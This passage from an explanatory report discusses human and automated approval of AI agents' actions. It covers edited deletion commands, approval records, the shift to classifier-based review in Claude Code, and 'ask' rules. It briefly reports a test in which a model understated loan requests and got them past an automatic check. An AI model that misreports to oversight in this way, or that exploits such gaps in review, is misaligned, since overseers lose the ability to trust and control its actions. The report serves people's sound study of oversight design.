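The shop's reviewer therefore wouldn't have to approve the edited deletion again, but the agent couldn't reword it without asking. Other actions based on the original command may need review too. If the agent has drafted an email telling staff that all the old orders are gone, the email is now wrong because of the edit.

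The evidence may also be out of date after an edit. Suppose the prompt showed that the original command would delete 40,000 rows. None of the four conditions requires a new count after the edit, so a reviewer who mistyped the condition in the edited command might not notice. A safer harness would rerun the count and show the result before deleting anything.

Bindschaedler and colleagues' design doesn't freeze the state of outside tools, so the data can also change before the command runs. If the reviewer excludes three disputed orders by number and a customer disputes a fourth overnight, the command still matches the approval and deletes the fourth order. Adding `AND disputed = false` would protect that order, so an edit that states a condition can stay correct for longer than one that lists cases.

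Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the records on 271,035 past decisions about code, translations and writing suggestions. Reusing decisions only in matching contexts would have avoided 16.8% of the translation reviews. A rule that let short, supposedly low-risk translations skip review would have raised this to 25.0%, but doubled disagreement with the recorded human decisions from 5.3% to 10.6%. The records let the researchers trace the increase to that rule. The researchers haven't compared the design with a working approval system, and the design offers little protection if the agent can reach the credential. They note that coding agents' terminals typically have access to the user's credentials.

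A sound record also can't correct false evidence. *Janus* (2026) describes another system that ties each approval to the exact proposal. In a test with loan payments, its automatic check refused every loan the model declared to be over its limit, but paid those whose requests the model understated.

### From individual prompts to automated checks

Many products now ask people to approve fewer individual actions. Michael and Roesner examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and automated review that they could barely see or control. In August, Anthropic made automated review the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. When the classifier that reviews actions blocks one, the agent looks for another approach or asks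 the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval.

Besides the study with planted commands, Anthropic compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those with automated review. Anthropic didn't assign users to the two modes at random, so people doing riskier work may have preferred manual approval. It still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

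With fewer prompts, reviewers say more before the work begins. The classifier reads the same instruction file as the agent, and Anthropic says it also enforces limits stated in conversation, such as "don't push until I review". A constraint no longer depends only on the model that proposes the actions, so violations should be less likely. However, a limit stated in conversation can be lost when the harness shortens the conversation. Because there are fewer prompts for a constraint to shorten, its value comes mainly from preventing mistakes. For actions that a person must always see, users can write an "ask" rule, which Anthropic says forces a prompt before the classifier runs.

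Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, describes cases where some of Anthropic's customers still want to approve an agent's actions themselves. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto turns off automated review and checks each call when working on production infrastructure, because "you're still responsible for what happens". A manager at Garner Health requires approval before the agent sends messages to other people. These accounts come from the vendor's own site, so they illustrate the practice but don't show how well it works.

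People also review work at a more finished stage. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, started an agent at 10 p.m. and had three sets of code changes to review in the morning. Rejecting the changes without a reason could waste much of the night's work, so spending a few minutes explaining what to fix is easier to justify than it would be for a single command. But the reviewer has to read the changes first, and Felder and colleagues note that people sometimes treat an approved plan as a substitute for the work and review the code less closely.

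A reviewer can comment on code changes after the agent makes them, because nobody has merged them yet. The shop's order deletion needs review before it runs, unless the tool keeps a copy of the orders. An "ask" rule for deletions would keep that approval prompt while automated review handled the routine queries, and the reviewer would have more reason to read the prompt if it appeared once a month instead of 50 times a day.
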